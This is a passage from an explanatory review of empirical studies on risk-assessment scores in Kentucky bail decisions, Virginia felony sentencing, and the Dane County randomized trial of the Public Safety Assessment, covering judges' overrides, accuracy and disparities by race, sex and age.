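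Evidence from other places supports the idea that judges worry about blame and respond to it, though it doesn't show that Kentucky's recommendation worked by reducing blame. In New York City, judges routinely said when releasing people that the law had forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man killed while free on low bail that was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. Angelova and colleagues, whom Albright also cites, found that judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime.

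Albright's results rule out only a narrow version of the information explanation. Judges heard "low", "moderate" or "high", without percentages. When the legislature recommended release for moderate-risk defendants, a judge could reasonably infer that "moderate" was less dangerous than she had assumed. That would change her prediction even if she had known every defendant's level for years. The juvenile court workers in McPhee and colleagues' experiment seemed to attach their own probabilities to such words, so judges plausibly did too. This explanation works less well for misdemeanour defendants with no points, whose low risk was already obvious.

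A simpler possibility is that judges were obeying the law. The recommendation came from a statute that made release without a secured bond the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some judges may have felt they should respect the legislature's wishes, whether or not anyone would blame them for doing otherwise. In a related theoretical model by McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), a recommendation can directly change how a decision-maker values the outcomes.

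Habit and convenience could also matter. After June 2011, a judge who wanted money bail for a low-risk defendant had to give a reason during a call that lasted only minutes. That took a few words, but it might be enough to make her reconsider an amount she had been setting by routine. The misdemeanour defendants fit this explanation well. Judges had been demanding money from about a third of them despite their clean records, and the recommendation ended the demand for more than 40% of those who would otherwise have faced it. These defendants posed so little risk that fear of blame seems unlikely to have driven most of those demands. A judge who is extremely afraid of blame might still have made them, so the result doesn't refute Albright's model.

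The fading of the law's effects is also some evidence against the blame explanation. The statute and its default remained in place, so judges should have kept whatever protection it gave them. Judges would be more likely to return to old habits if the law had worked by drawing their attention to how they set bail. But protection from blame might also wear off, for example if voters punished a judge who had followed the recommendation.

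Research on sentencing supports the view that recommendations affect judges' decisions, but it doesn't settle why. Bushway, Owens and Piehl, in a 2012 study that Albright cites, used arithmetic mistakes in sentencing guidelines that gave some judges a recommendation too high or too low for the case. Those judges' sentences moved in the direction of the mistake. A judge who doesn't notice the mistake may wrongly believe that the recommendation contains good information about the offender. She may also follow it out of duty, convenience or fear of criticism.

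Comparing judges by their exposure to blame would provide a better test. If protection from blame drives the effect, it should be stronger shortly before elections and for charges that attract news coverage, and weaker for misdemeanours that draw little attention and for judges about to retire. If convenience matters most, the effect should grow when overriding takes more work. Stevenson and Doleac make a similar comparison between states. In New Jersey, the governor appoints judges, two successive governors supported bail reform, and jail populations fell sharply after a reform that included risk assessment. But New Jersey adopted a package of changes to bail, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of how the state selects its judges.

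### Which defendants gained

Judges who predicted misconduct more accurately would release more people with no more misconduct, or the same number with less. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could cut the jail population by 42% with no change in crime. In Kentucky, releases and misconduct both rose after HB 463, which could happen if judges had become more willing to release people but learned nothing about who was risky.

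Albright's results for individual scores give a better idea of whether judges changed whom they chose. If judges had started to use the checklist to pick out the safest defendants, most of the extra lenient bail should have gone to people with the fewest points. Instead, it rose by 10 to 20 percentage points at every score from 0 to 13. Adding Albright's estimates to the earlier rates shows how little the ordering changed:

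| Points | Lenient bail before | Estimated effect of the law | Implied rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | +14.8 | about 75% |
| 13 | 18% | +10.1 | about 28% |

After the law, about a quarter of the defendants with no points still faced money bail, while more than a quarter of those with 13 points did not. Judges may have had good reasons in some of these cases, since they heard details by telephone that the checklist leaves out. But if they had used the extra leniency to follow the checklist's ranking, they would have released the remaining defendants with no points first.

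The recommendation also roughly doubled the gap in how judges treated defendants with 13 and 14 points, although the two groups were about equally likely to offend or miss court. Any cut-off has this effect on people just above and below it, which may be acceptable if the recommendation improves decisions for everyone else.

The rise in lenient bail and the judges' frequent overrides cannot establish how accurate the judges were, because no one can observe how the defendants who stayed in jail would have behaved if released. This is known as the selective labels problem. The median judge overrode the recommendation in nearly two thirds of cases, and may have had excellent private information or only preferred a stricter threshold than the legislature did. Comparing lenient and strict judges at equal release rates could help separate these explanations, and Kentucky's judges differ enough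 in leniency to make that comparison attractive. But many of them work in different counties and see different defendants, so a lower rate of misconduct in one court may reflect differences in the defendants rather than in the judges' accuracy.

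## Virginia: risk scores in felony sentencing

Virginia gives judges a risk score after conviction, when they decide whether to send someone to jail or prison and for how long. Judges also consider blame and mercy, so a judge who overrides a recommendation based on the score may still think the score is accurate. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, evaluated the scores using records from the early 2000s, when Virginia introduced them.

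### Two tools with opposite purposes

In 1994, Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free prison beds for the people who would now stay longer, it also set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. A new state body, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, had to build a tool to select whom to divert. Garrett and Monahan, in *Judging Risk*, describe Virginia as the first state to put risk assessment into its sentencing guidelines for this purpose. The commission later built a second tool, for sex offenders, which allowed longer sentences. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), an earlier working paper version of the study with the same title, describes both tools.

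| | Nonviolent tool | Sex offender tool |
|---|---|---|
| Statewide from | July 2002 | July 2001 |
| Built from | 1,500 nonviolent offenders | 579 sex offenders |
| Event predicted | New felony conviction within three years of release | Arrest for a new sex offence or other crime against a person within five years of release |
| Facts scored | Type of offence, additional offences, age, sex, employment, marital status, recent arrests or confinement, prior felonies, prior incarcerations | Age, education, employment, relationship to the victim, place and type of offence, prior arrests and incarcerations, prior treatment |
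| Cut-offs | One, meant to pick out the lowest-risk 25% | Three |
| Effect on the recommendation | Diversion for people below the cut-off | Top of the recommended range rises by 50%, 100% or 300% |

The nonviolent tool covers people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who have no violent convictions and for whom the guidelines recommend jail or prison. For someone facing jail (up to 12 months), diversion means probation or another sentence without confinement. For someone facing prison, it can also mean a shorter jail term. The tool gives a lot of weight to age, adding 13 points for being under 30 compared with 9 for five or more prior adult incarcerations.

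A probation officer or prosecutor fills in the worksheets, and a box on the cover sheet shows whether the tool recommends diversion. The judge can look up the score in the pages behind the cover sheet, but the score only ranks defendants and doesn't give a probability of reoffending.

Judges in Virginia must explain in writing any sentence outside the guidelines. A recommendation for diversion adds diversion to the range of acceptable sentences without removing the ordinary jail or prison term, so a judge can ignore the recommendation without explaining why. *Judicial Appraisals of Risk Assessment in Sentencing* (2018), a survey by Monahan, Metz and Garrett, found that most judges wanted to keep that freedom. A strong majority agreed that sentencing should take account of the risk of reoffending, but a strong majority also said that the alternatives to imprisonment in their area were inadequate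 at best. A judge may therefore accept that a defendant is low-risk but have nowhere suitable to send him.

According to Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing*, the sex offender tool led to longer sentences for people convicted of sexual assault but shorter sentences for people convicted of rape. The state had raised only the top of the recommended range for rape, but for sexual assault it had also raised the lower end, which made leniency harder.

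The 2019 version estimated that incarceration for rape fell by 5 percentage points, from about 96%. Several judges told the researchers that a low score gave them a second opinion to point to if a lenient sentence went wrong. Albright offers the same explanation for Kentucky, and it is similarly hard to confirm. The estimated fall of about 24% in sentence length disappeared when the researchers widened the comparison to nine years of cases, but the fall in incarceration remained.

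### Sentences moved in both directions

To study the nonviolent tool, Stevenson and Doleac matched the commission's records of felony sentences to court records that gave race, sex and later charges. Their main comparison in the published version covers about 64,700 people sentenced in the two years before or after July 2002. People ineligible for the tool serve as the control group, as high-risk defendants did in Albright's Kentucky study.

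The results describe what happened after Virginia introduced the tool, which is not quite the same as how judges responded when they read a score. Nearly 90% of felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, and in many of those the prosecutor had already negotiated the sentence. About 30% of people who appeared eligible never received a score.

A second analysis, also like one of Albright's, compares people just above and just below the cut-off. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) reports sentences about 24% longer just above the cut-off, or 1.75 months on an average of 10.7. The 2019 estimate was almost the same, at 23%, but the published one uses a smaller sample and is less certain. The true difference could be from about 2% to 45%. In the 2019 analysis, people just above the cut-off were also 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison.

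The effect extended beyond people near the cut-off. No scores exist for people sentenced before the tool arrived, so the researchers predicted scores from the offence, age and criminal record. After July 2002, sentences rose with predicted risk about 30% more steeply than before. In the 2019 analysis, sentences for the riskiest fifth of defendants rose by about 10% compared with the middle fifth, and those for the safest fifth fell by about 7%.

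These changes cancelled out. The table shows the estimated effect of introducing the tool on everyone eligible for it.

| Outcome | 2019 version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | +0.3 points | +1.0 points |
| Sentence length | about +3% | about +4% |
| New felony conviction within three years of sentencing | +1.0 points | +0.8 points |
| New felony conviction within three years of release | not reported | +1.6 points |

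The published version uses four years of cases instead of the five in the 2019 version, and it measures sentence length slightly differently. The main consequence is that the rise in reoffending measured from sentencing is no longer statistically significant. The changes in incarceration and sentence length are not significant either. The margin of error on incarceration runs from a fall of 0.7 percentage points to a rise of 2.7, so the tool fell far short of diverting an extra quarter of these offenders.

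A tool that only recommended leniency could still make some sentences longer, because judges also noticed when the box recommending it was empty. Just over a third of the people scored fell below the cut-off. Suppose 34 people in a group of 100 fall below it, and judges divert an extra 10% of those 34. That spares about 3.4 people jail or prison. If an empty box makes judges 5 percentage points less likely to divert the other 66, about 3.3 more people go to jail or prison, and the total number incarcerated hardly changes.

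Moving jail terms from lower-risk to higher-risk people should still have prevented some crime. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that it did, but the reduction may have been too small to detect. In 2019, they estimated that a year in jail lowers the chance of a new felony charge within that year by 14 percentage points for the lowest-scoring third of defendants and by 27 points for the highest-scoring third. Moving jail terms from 3.4 low-scoring people to 3.4 high-scoring people in every 100 defendants would therefore prevent new charges for about 0.4 people per 100. The published estimate for new felony charges within a year of sentencing has a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way, which is too wide to detect a reduction of that size.

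The 1.6-point rise in convictions after release is harder to dismiss as chance, since its standard error is 0.6 points. But it is one of many measures in the appendix, and new felony charges after release did not rise significantly. The measure also leaves out crime prevented by keeping people locked up, which is the main way the tool was supposed to improve safety.

The score offered only limited help, with an AUC of 0.579, lower than those of the common pretrial tools. This is partly because Virginia's tool ranks people with similar nonviolent convictions, without the easy comparisons that raise the AUC elsewhere. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complex model with more information, including race, and its AUC was only 0.591, so a better formula using the same kinds of records would probably have made little difference.

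Another possibility is that imprisonment made the riskier people more likely to offend afterwards, cancelling the benefit of locking them up. The 2019 version tested this by comparing people on either side of the cut-off. Those just above it were about 8 percentage points less likely than those just below to face a new felony charge within three years, which does not support the idea that prison made things worse. But the size of the difference is doubtful. It is surprisingly large, even allowing for longer terms, because the cut-off changed the chance of incarceration by only 6 or 7 points, and the result for felony convictions was not significant.

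The tool also seems to have lost influence. The jump in sentence length at the cut-off was largest in the first two years, shrank in the third, and was mostly indistinguishable from zero after that. Judges diverted 45–50% of low-risk people in the early years and 35–40% by 2017. Some of that fall may have occurred because the commission raised the cut-off by three points in July 2004 and so began recommending diversion for somewhat riskier people. Judges may have paid attention at first because of training and novelty, or they may have tried the tool and decided it added little. In the judges' survey, only half said they always or almost always considered the score, and 38% said they relied mainly on their own experience.

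### Who received lighter and heavier sentences

Judges often overrode the tool in both directions. In the 2019 version of the study, they diverted 44% of the people for whom the tool recommended diversion and 16% of those for whom it did not. *Risk Assessment as Policy*, a later article, reports that judges in the study overrode 57% of recommendations for diversion and 27% of recommendations against it. The first figure is close to the 56% in the 2019 version, but the second is much higher than the 16% there, perhaps because a later version counted more sentences as diversion.

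To see who benefited, Stevenson and Doleac compared people who had the same risk score, guideline sentence and judge. The published estimates below are converted from the differences in log sentence length in the appendix.

| Group | Difference in sentence length |
|---|---|
| Under 23, compared with older | 23% shorter |
| Female, compared with male | 12% shorter |
| Married, compared with unmarried | 8% shorter |
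| Unemployed, compared with employed | 7% shorter |
| Black, compared with other defendants | 13% longer |

The 2019 version looked only at whether judges granted diversion and did not examine marriage. Its evidence on race was narrower. Black defendants above the cut-off were about 3 percentage points less likely to receive diversion than similar white defendants, but it found no significant difference among defendants below the cut-off.

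Unemployment raises a person's risk score, but judges gave unemployed people shorter sentences than employed people with the same score. They may have felt sympathy for people who stole or sold drugs because they were poor. Married people already get a lower score, and judges reduced their sentences further. That could be double-counting, as with Green and Chen's laypeople, or concern for the family.

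The score does not include race, so judges might have thought that Black defendants were riskier than their scores suggested. Stevenson and Doleac checked this by adding their own prediction of reoffending, which did use race. The 13% difference barely changed, so a reasonable correction for risk is unlikely to explain it. However, the records may omit details of the offence or the plea negotiations that affected sentences.

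Even so, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that the statewide racial gap in sentencing, with Black defendants already receiving harsher sentences, did not change when the tool arrived. The estimates are quite uncertain, though, and allow for a relative increase of up to about 13% in sentences for Black defendants. Among the judges whose sentences changed most at the cut-off, sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17% relative to those for white defendants. This suggests that heavier use of the score might widen the gap, but it can't show by how much, because those judges may differ from others in more than their use of the score.

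### Youth as danger and youth as a reason for mercy

Judges departed from the risk score most on age. In the 2019 data, people under 23 were 15 percentage points less likely to fall below the cut-off than older people with the same guideline sentence. But judges were 6 to 7 points more likely to divert these younger people than older people with similar scores, whether or not the tool recommended it.

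Leniency toward young defendants would be a serious mistake if preventing crime were the only aim, because young people reoffend more. But criminal law has long treated youth as a reason for lighter punishment, on the view that young people are more impulsive, less to blame and likely to grow out of crime. Every American state has separate courts for juveniles, and several have special provisions for young adults.

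A small extension of the earlier rule for release shows how a judge can predict perfectly and still spare the riskier person. If she gives a false negative $w$ times the weight of a false positive, she releases anyone whose risk is below $1/(1+w)$. Suppose that she also thinks needlessly locking up a young person is $h$ times as bad as needlessly locking up an older one. For young people, the limit becomes

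$$p < \frac{h}{h+w}.$$

With $w = 3$, she releases older people whose risk is below 25%. With $h = 2$, she releases young people whose risk is below 40%. She therefore releases a 20-year-old with a 35% risk and jails a 40-year-old with a 30% risk, although she has judged both risks correctly. A researcher who counted only new crimes would record this as a prediction error.

Stevenson and Doleac think that something like this happened in Virginia, and that earlier studies may have overestimated how badly judges predict. Their best evidence is that even the judges who responded most to the cut-off protected young defendants from most of the score's effect.

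The pattern of sentences alone can't settle the question, because a judge who ignored age would also look merciful. A 20-year-old and a 40-year-old can have the same score only if the 20-year-old has 13 fewer points from other facts, such as prior convictions or unemployment. A judge who looked only at those facts would give the 20-year-old the lighter sentence. Comparing people with the same guideline sentence removes some but not all of this difference, since the guidelines reflect the offence and the record. It also doesn't show whether a judge ignored age on principle or because she didn't realise how strongly it predicts reoffending. To find out, researchers would have to ask judges to estimate the risk separately from choosing the sentence, as McPhee and colleagues did with juvenile court workers.

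Judges reduced the tool's effect on young people, but across several versions of the published analysis, introducing it still raised the chance of incarceration for people under 23 by 4 to 5 percentage points relative to older people.

### If judges had followed every recommendation

Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had followed the tool strictly. They replaced each scored person's sentence with the one a fixed rule would have given, then repeated the comparison over time. The result depends heavily on the rule, because a recommendation of diversion doesn't specify an exact sentence, and the tool includes no recommendation for people above the cut-off.

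The appendix reports four versions. In the table, "standard diversion" means no confinement for people facing jail and 12 months in jail for people facing prison. "Average sentence" means everyone above the cut-off gets the average sentence for people with the same score and guideline recommendation. The last three columns show percentage-point changes in the chance of jail or prison.

| Below the cut-off | Above the cut-off | Everyone eligible | Under 23, relative to older | Black, relative to others |
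|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confinement | Actual sentence | −19.3 | +12.1 | +3.4 |
| Standard diversion | Actual sentence | −7.3 | +7.6 | −0.2 |
| Standard diversion | Average sentence | +4.7 | +11.4 | −2.3 |
| No confinement | Average sentence | −7.3 | +15.8 | +1.2 |

Three of the four versions reduce incarceration, which the tool failed to do in practice. The fourth does not, probably more because of the averaging than because of the score. Judges had spared some people above the cut-off from incarceration. Replacing their actual sentences with an average, which is almost never zero, sends nearly all of them to jail for at least a short time. This switch adds exactly 12 points to the incarceration rate, whichever rule applies below the cut-off.

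The figures for young people are relative to older people, so they don't always mean that more young people would have been locked up. About 27% of eligible defendants were under 23. In the first version, that share implies that incarceration would have fallen by about 23 percentage points for older people and 10 for the young. The fall is larger for older people because more of them score below the cut-off. In the last version, incarceration would have fallen by about 12 points for older people and risen by about 4 for the young. It rises for the young because this rule also removes the leniency that judges had shown to those with high scores. A state that followed the tool only when it recommended leniency could avoid most of that harm.

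The results for race are weaker. In 2019, the researchers estimated that strict adherence would raise incarceration of Black defendants by 3.8 points relative to white defendants. None of the four published estimates for incarceration is statistically significant, and two are negative. Under the first rule, however, sentences for Black defendants would become about 18% longer relative to others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. White defendants benefit most from a rule that gives no confinement to anyone below the cut-off, because they fall below it more often. Judges were already sentencing Black defendants more harshly, in line with the score, but were treating young people more leniently than the score implied. Strict adherence would therefore affect the age gap more than the racial gap.

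Reoffending is much harder to simulate because of the selective labels problem. In the 2019 version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac declined to try, calling inferences about what imprisoned people would have done highly speculative. The simplest approach is to assume that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score.

Suppose judges divert 44 of 100 people with the same low score and imprison the other 56, and 10% of those diverted reoffend. The simulation assumes that the 56 would reoffend at the same rate if diverted, which would add 5.6 reoffenders. But if judges had used private information to imprison the more dangerous people, the true rate among the 56 might be 15%. Diverting them would then add 8.4 reoffenders, and the simulation would make strict adherence look safer than it is.

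The bias could also make the simulation exaggerate the danger. The score gives everyone under 30 the same 13 points, although a 20-year-old is probably riskier than a 29-year-old. If judges used diversion to spare the youngest, the people they released would be riskier than the people they imprisoned with the same score. If the true reoffending rate among the 56 were 8%, diverting them would add only about 4.5 reoffenders.

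The recorded facts show no clear sign of either bias. In 2019, judges' choices of which low-risk people to divert were not significantly related to the researchers' own prediction of reoffending, which used exact age and a fuller criminal record. That test can't detect information that only the judge had, so the greater concern is that a simulation would underestimate the amount of crime.

The estimate that a year behind bars prevents new felony charges for 14% of the lowest-scoring third allows a rough check without the same-score assumption. It comes from people just above and just below the cutoff where the guidelines switch from recommending jail to prison. Under the first rule in the table, about 19 more people in every 100 would avoid confinement. If each would otherwise have spent a full year inside, about 2.7 more people would face a new felony charge in that year. The true number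 is probably lower, since many would have served only a few months. However, people far from the cutoff may behave differently, and the calculation doesn't cover later years.

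## Dane County, Wisconsin: a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County, Wisconsin, gave court officials the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) at a random half of defendants' first hearings and withheld it at the other half. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the first randomized trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions in real criminal cases. Researchers in Kentucky and Virginia had to compare decisions before and after a statewide change.

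The county, which contains the state capital, Madison, adopted the PSA partly out of concern about racial disparities. The trial's interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), mentions local campaigners' claim that Black people made up 48% of the county's prisoners but 5–6% of its residents.

### Nine facts, three scores and a local rule

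*If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of how judges respond to explanations of the PSA, includes a sample printout that shows the nine facts the tool uses. They are the defendant's age at arrest, whether the current offence is violent, whether another charge was pending, any earlier misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, any court dates missed in the past two years, any missed before then, and any earlier sentence of incarceration. The tool doesn't use race or gender. Officials can find all nine facts in existing records, so they don't need to interview the defendant, whereas Kentucky's officers did interview defendants for the checklist they used in 2011.

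The formula turns these facts into three outputs: a score from 1 to 6 for failure to appear, another from 1 to 6 for new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent criminal activity. Every court that uses the PSA calculates these the same way, but each jurisdiction writes its own Decision Making Framework (DMF), a rule that combines the scores with local law, policy and resources to produce a recommendation. Two counties can therefore recommend different treatment for defendants with identical scores.

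Dane County's framework recommends either a signature bond (a written promise to return to court) or cash bail, along with a level of supervision. Wisconsin has no bail bond companies, so defendants given cash bail must deposit the money themselves. As in Kentucky, some pay and go home. Some defendants given signature bonds stay in jail because another authority, such as immigration, has asked the jail to hold them.

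### Even and odd case numbers

Officials called commissioners run first hearings in Dane County, and judges normally take over afterwards. The academic papers on the trial refer to the commissioners as judges. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and staff calculated the PSA for all of them. For even-numbered cases, the commissioner received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. Prosecutors couldn't see the case numbers in advance, so they couldn't steer a case into one group.

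Commissioners in both groups had private information. They read a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and defence lawyers sometimes told them about the defendant's job, family and time in the area. The trial left out people charged with misdemeanours who had already paid a standard amount to leave jail before the hearing.

The same commissioners decided cases with and without the score, which may have hidden some of its effect. A commissioner who sees a score at every second hearing may learn how common new arrests are and apply that knowledge at the other hearings. Laypeople in Green and Chen's second set of experiments also seemed to learn from earlier scores. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, use only each person's first arrest in the trial, to make it more plausible that one case did not affect another. This keeps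 a defendant from appearing in both groups, but commissioners could still learn from other defendants' cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges and Dane County cases to study a related problem, how judges' biases could distort a trial's estimates.

The analysis also assumes that the score affects a defendant's behaviour only through the bail decision. Prosecutors and defence lawyers could see the printout too, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). The assumption still holds if lawyers used the printout to argue about bail. It would fail if lawyers told defendants about their scores and this changed the defendants' behaviour, though this seems unlikely to have mattered much.

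### Who received cash bail

The interim data cover 1,891 people arrested in the first 12 months of the trial, with a year of follow-up for each. The table is calculated from the counts Ben-Michael and colleagues report.

| | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail when the framework recommended it | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Cash bail when it recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
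| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

When commissioners saw the PSA, they agreed with its recommendations more often, by 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. They rejected 162 of 335 recommendations for cash bail when they saw the PSA and 195 of 344 when they did not. But the overall share of defendants given cash bail hardly changed.

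The score changed who got cash bail more than how many people got it. In every 100 cases, the framework recommended cash bail for about 36 people. Seeing the recommendation led commissioners to set cash bail for about three more of those 36 people, and about two fewer of the other 64, than they otherwise would have. Sentences in Virginia similarly moved in both directions.

Kentucky's legislature had recommended far more leniency than judges there were used to showing, but Dane County's framework was harsher than its commissioners. It recommended cash bail for 36% of people, while commissioners set it for 25%. When commissioners departed from the recommendation, they were therefore usually more lenient, whether or not they had seen the printout.

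Greiner and colleagues also found that the type and amount of bail varied less among cases with the PSA, an effect they describe as strong. This could mean that commissioners treated similar defendants more alike, which has some value whether or not they predicted better.

### Whether commissioners became more accurate

A false positive in this trial is a person given cash bail who would not have offended if released on a signature bond. Nobody can count these people directly, so Ben-Michael and colleagues work out how much the PSA changed the number of false positives. Because cases were randomly assigned, as in the invented example of 70 and 75 releases near the start, if the PSA raises correct releases by one percentage point, it must lower false positives by one point.

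Imai and colleagues give the counts for new criminal activity in an earlier version of the interim data:

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new offence (false negative) | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) | −1.1 points |
| Signature bond, no new offence (correct release) | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) | +0.7 points |
| Cash bail, outcome on a signature bond unknown | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) | +0.4 points |

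The misclassification rate fell by about 1.7 points, with false negatives down 1.1 points and false positives down 0.7 (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). Leniency can't account for the difference, since the two groups had almost the same share of signature bonds. But the difference could easily be due to chance, because the margin of error on this simple comparison is about 7 points either way.

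Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and adjusted for the facts of each case. They found no significant change in the misclassification rate, false positives or false negatives, either overall or among men, women, white people or non-white people. They found similar results when they looked separately at cases where the framework recommended cash bail and cases where it recommended a signature bond, with no sign that having the printout made commissioners better at choosing when to override its recommendation.

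The researchers describe the estimates as relatively precise. The adjustment should narrow the 7-point margin, but it would have to narrow it a great deal to reveal a gain of the size one could reasonably expect. For example, the score would be separating people with very different risks if 40% of those whom commissioners moved onto cash bail would have offended on a signature bond, compared with only 20% of those they moved off it. Moving three people onto cash bail in every 100 cases would then prevent 1.2 false negatives and create 1.8 false positives. Moving two people off it would remove 1.6 false positives and create 0.4 false negatives. Together, these changes would reduce errors by only 0.6 per 100 cases. A trial of this size could miss that improvement, so the null result shows that the PSA did not greatly improve decisions but gives little evidence about whether it improved them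 slightly.

### Following the recommendation in every case

No group in the trial automatically received the bail the framework recommended, so the accuracy of the score alone is harder to establish. The framework and the commissioner make the same errors when they agree, so the comparison depends on the cases in which they disagree.

In 195 of the 943 cases without the PSA (20.7%), the commissioner chose a signature bond when the framework recommended cash bail, and the data include what those people did next. In another 89 (9.4%), the commissioner set cash bail when the framework recommended a signature bond. Nobody knows how those 89 people would have behaved on a signature bond, so researchers can only consider the two extremes, in which all of them would have offended or none would.

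The table assumes, for illustration, that 30% of the 195 went on to offend, about the rate among everyone with a signature bond. It shows how following every recommendation would change the number of errors per 100 cases, compared with commissioners who don't see the PSA.

| How the 9.4 people with unknown outcomes would behave | False negatives | False positives | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None would offend | −6.2 | +5.1 | −1.1 |
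| All would offend | +3.2 | +14.5 | +17.7 |

False positives rise at both extremes. False negatives could rise or fall, and so could total errors, though most of the range is an increase. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated limits of this kind from the real outcomes. They narrowed the limits by also using the cases with the PSA, where fewer outcomes were unknown because commissioners set cash bail against the recommendation less often.

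The results for new criminal activity follow the same pattern as the example. Following every recommendation would produce substantially more false positives than commissioners did on their own, with no significant difference in false negatives. For non-white defendants, the overall misclassification rate was significantly higher. A county that adopted the PSA out of concern about racial disparities would have reason to worry about that result if it planned to make the recommendations binding.

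How much this counts against the score alone depends on how bad an unnecessary demand for cash bail is. Let $c$ be the cost of a false positive relative to a false negative, which is the inverse of the weight $w$ used earlier for release decisions. In the example, even the extreme most favourable to the framework leaves it worse than the commissioners when

$$5.1\,c > 6.2, \quad\text{or}\quad c > 1.2.$$

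In the real data, after allowing for chance, people without the score do better than the score alone at ratios of 1.78 and above for new criminal activity, the outcome the published paper concentrates on. The preprint, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), puts the threshold at 1.63 for failure to appear and 0.35 for new violent criminal activity. Below these thresholds, the evidence doesn't favour either one. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested ratios from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the score alone was preferable.

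These results are a little weaker than the paper's claim that the score alone is less accurate. When the two kinds of error count equally ($c = 1$), the overall comparison for new criminal activity is inconclusive. For violent crime, the ratio of 0.35 means that commissioners do better even if a false negative is nearly three times as bad as a false positive. Many people would think a violent crime is far more than three times as bad as an unnecessary demand for bail, and for them the trial doesn't settle whether commissioners or the score alone does better. The figure for failure to appear also deserves some caution, because the rate among the same 1,891 people is 29% in Imai and colleagues' paper and 18% in the later one. It seems to depend heavily on how the researchers processed the court records.

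The comparison also mixes accuracy with severity, because the framework recommends cash bail more often than commissioners set it. Raising the framework's threshold until the two rates matched would test the PSA's predictions more fairly. Imai and colleagues conclude that the recommendations may be unnecessarily severe unless a new crime is considered harmful enough. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) uses the trial's data to look for better scoring and recommendation rules that are still simple enough for a court to inspect.

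Ben-Michael and colleagues also searched for the cases where showing the PSA would help most. Their best rule was to show it only when both six-point scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on. Compared with never showing it, this lowered the estimated misclassification rate by one percentage point. Another trial would be needed to confirm the result, because the gain is small and was found by searching through many possible rules.

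In 2024, they also tested a general-purpose language model in place of the PSA. They gave Llama 3, an open model from Meta, the PSA's inputs for each defendant and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. The model produced many more false positives than the commissioners and did not significantly reduce false negatives. This result comes from one model and one prompt, which told the model to set cash bail if the risks were "too high" without defining that. The model therefore had to choose its own threshold. Its severity may reflect that choice more than its ability to rank defendants, and newer models might choose differently.

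### Women, men and race

Imai and colleagues found tentative signs that the PSA made commissioners more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores. The table shows the share of each group who received a signature bond, calculated from the study's counts.

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 155 of 196 (79%) | 171 of 204 (84%) |
| Men | 550 of 747 (74%) | 534 of 744 (72%) |
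| White defendants | 380 of 496 (77%) | 380 of 507 (75%) |
| Non-white defendants | 325 of 447 (73%) | 325 of 441 (74%) |

The gap between women and men grew from 5.5 to 12 points. With only 400 women in the data, the margin of error on that 6.6-point change is about 9 points either way, so the change could well be due to chance. Even if it is real, it isn't necessarily a mistake, since a commissioner may know that tools that ignore gender tend to overestimate women's risk.

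The gap between white and non-white defendants shrank from about 4 points to 1, a change that could also easily be due to chance. Imai and colleagues conclude that the PSA had little effect on racial differences. The data rule out a very large effect in either direction, but not a moderate one.

### What the full trial found

The interim report covered 12 of the trial's 30 months and half of the planned two-year follow-up, which Greiner and colleagues put at roughly a fifth of the eventual information. Danser and colleagues presented the final results to the county in January 2024. The PSA had again moved commissioners modestly towards its recommendations. They give the figures for defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity:

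| Decision | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Higher cash bail | 23% | 25% |

The 13-point fall in signature bonds and the 11-point rise in low cash bail are both statistically significant. But among all defendants, about the same share had new criminal activity in the PSA group (28%) as in the other group (27%). Danser and colleagues found no significant effect on violent offences, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended, or measures of racial fairness.

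Local officials gave the same account in a later newsletter, the Dane County Community Justice Council's *A Renewed Vision for the Future*, and noted that the trial had found no harm. If the 1,891 interim cases were about 40% of the total, as Ben-Michael and colleagues indicate, the full trial had roughly 4,700 cases. The margin of error on the one-point difference in new criminal activity would then be about 2.5 percentage points either way. The results therefore rule out a large fall in crime, but not a fall of one point.

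The final summary reports what happened to defendants but, unlike the interim papers, not how many decisions were mistakes. A commissioner could become more accurate without any change in crime, for example by requiring cash bail from fewer harmless people. That should reduce the time defendants spend in jail, unless the people spared bail could have paid it, but there was no sign of a reduction.

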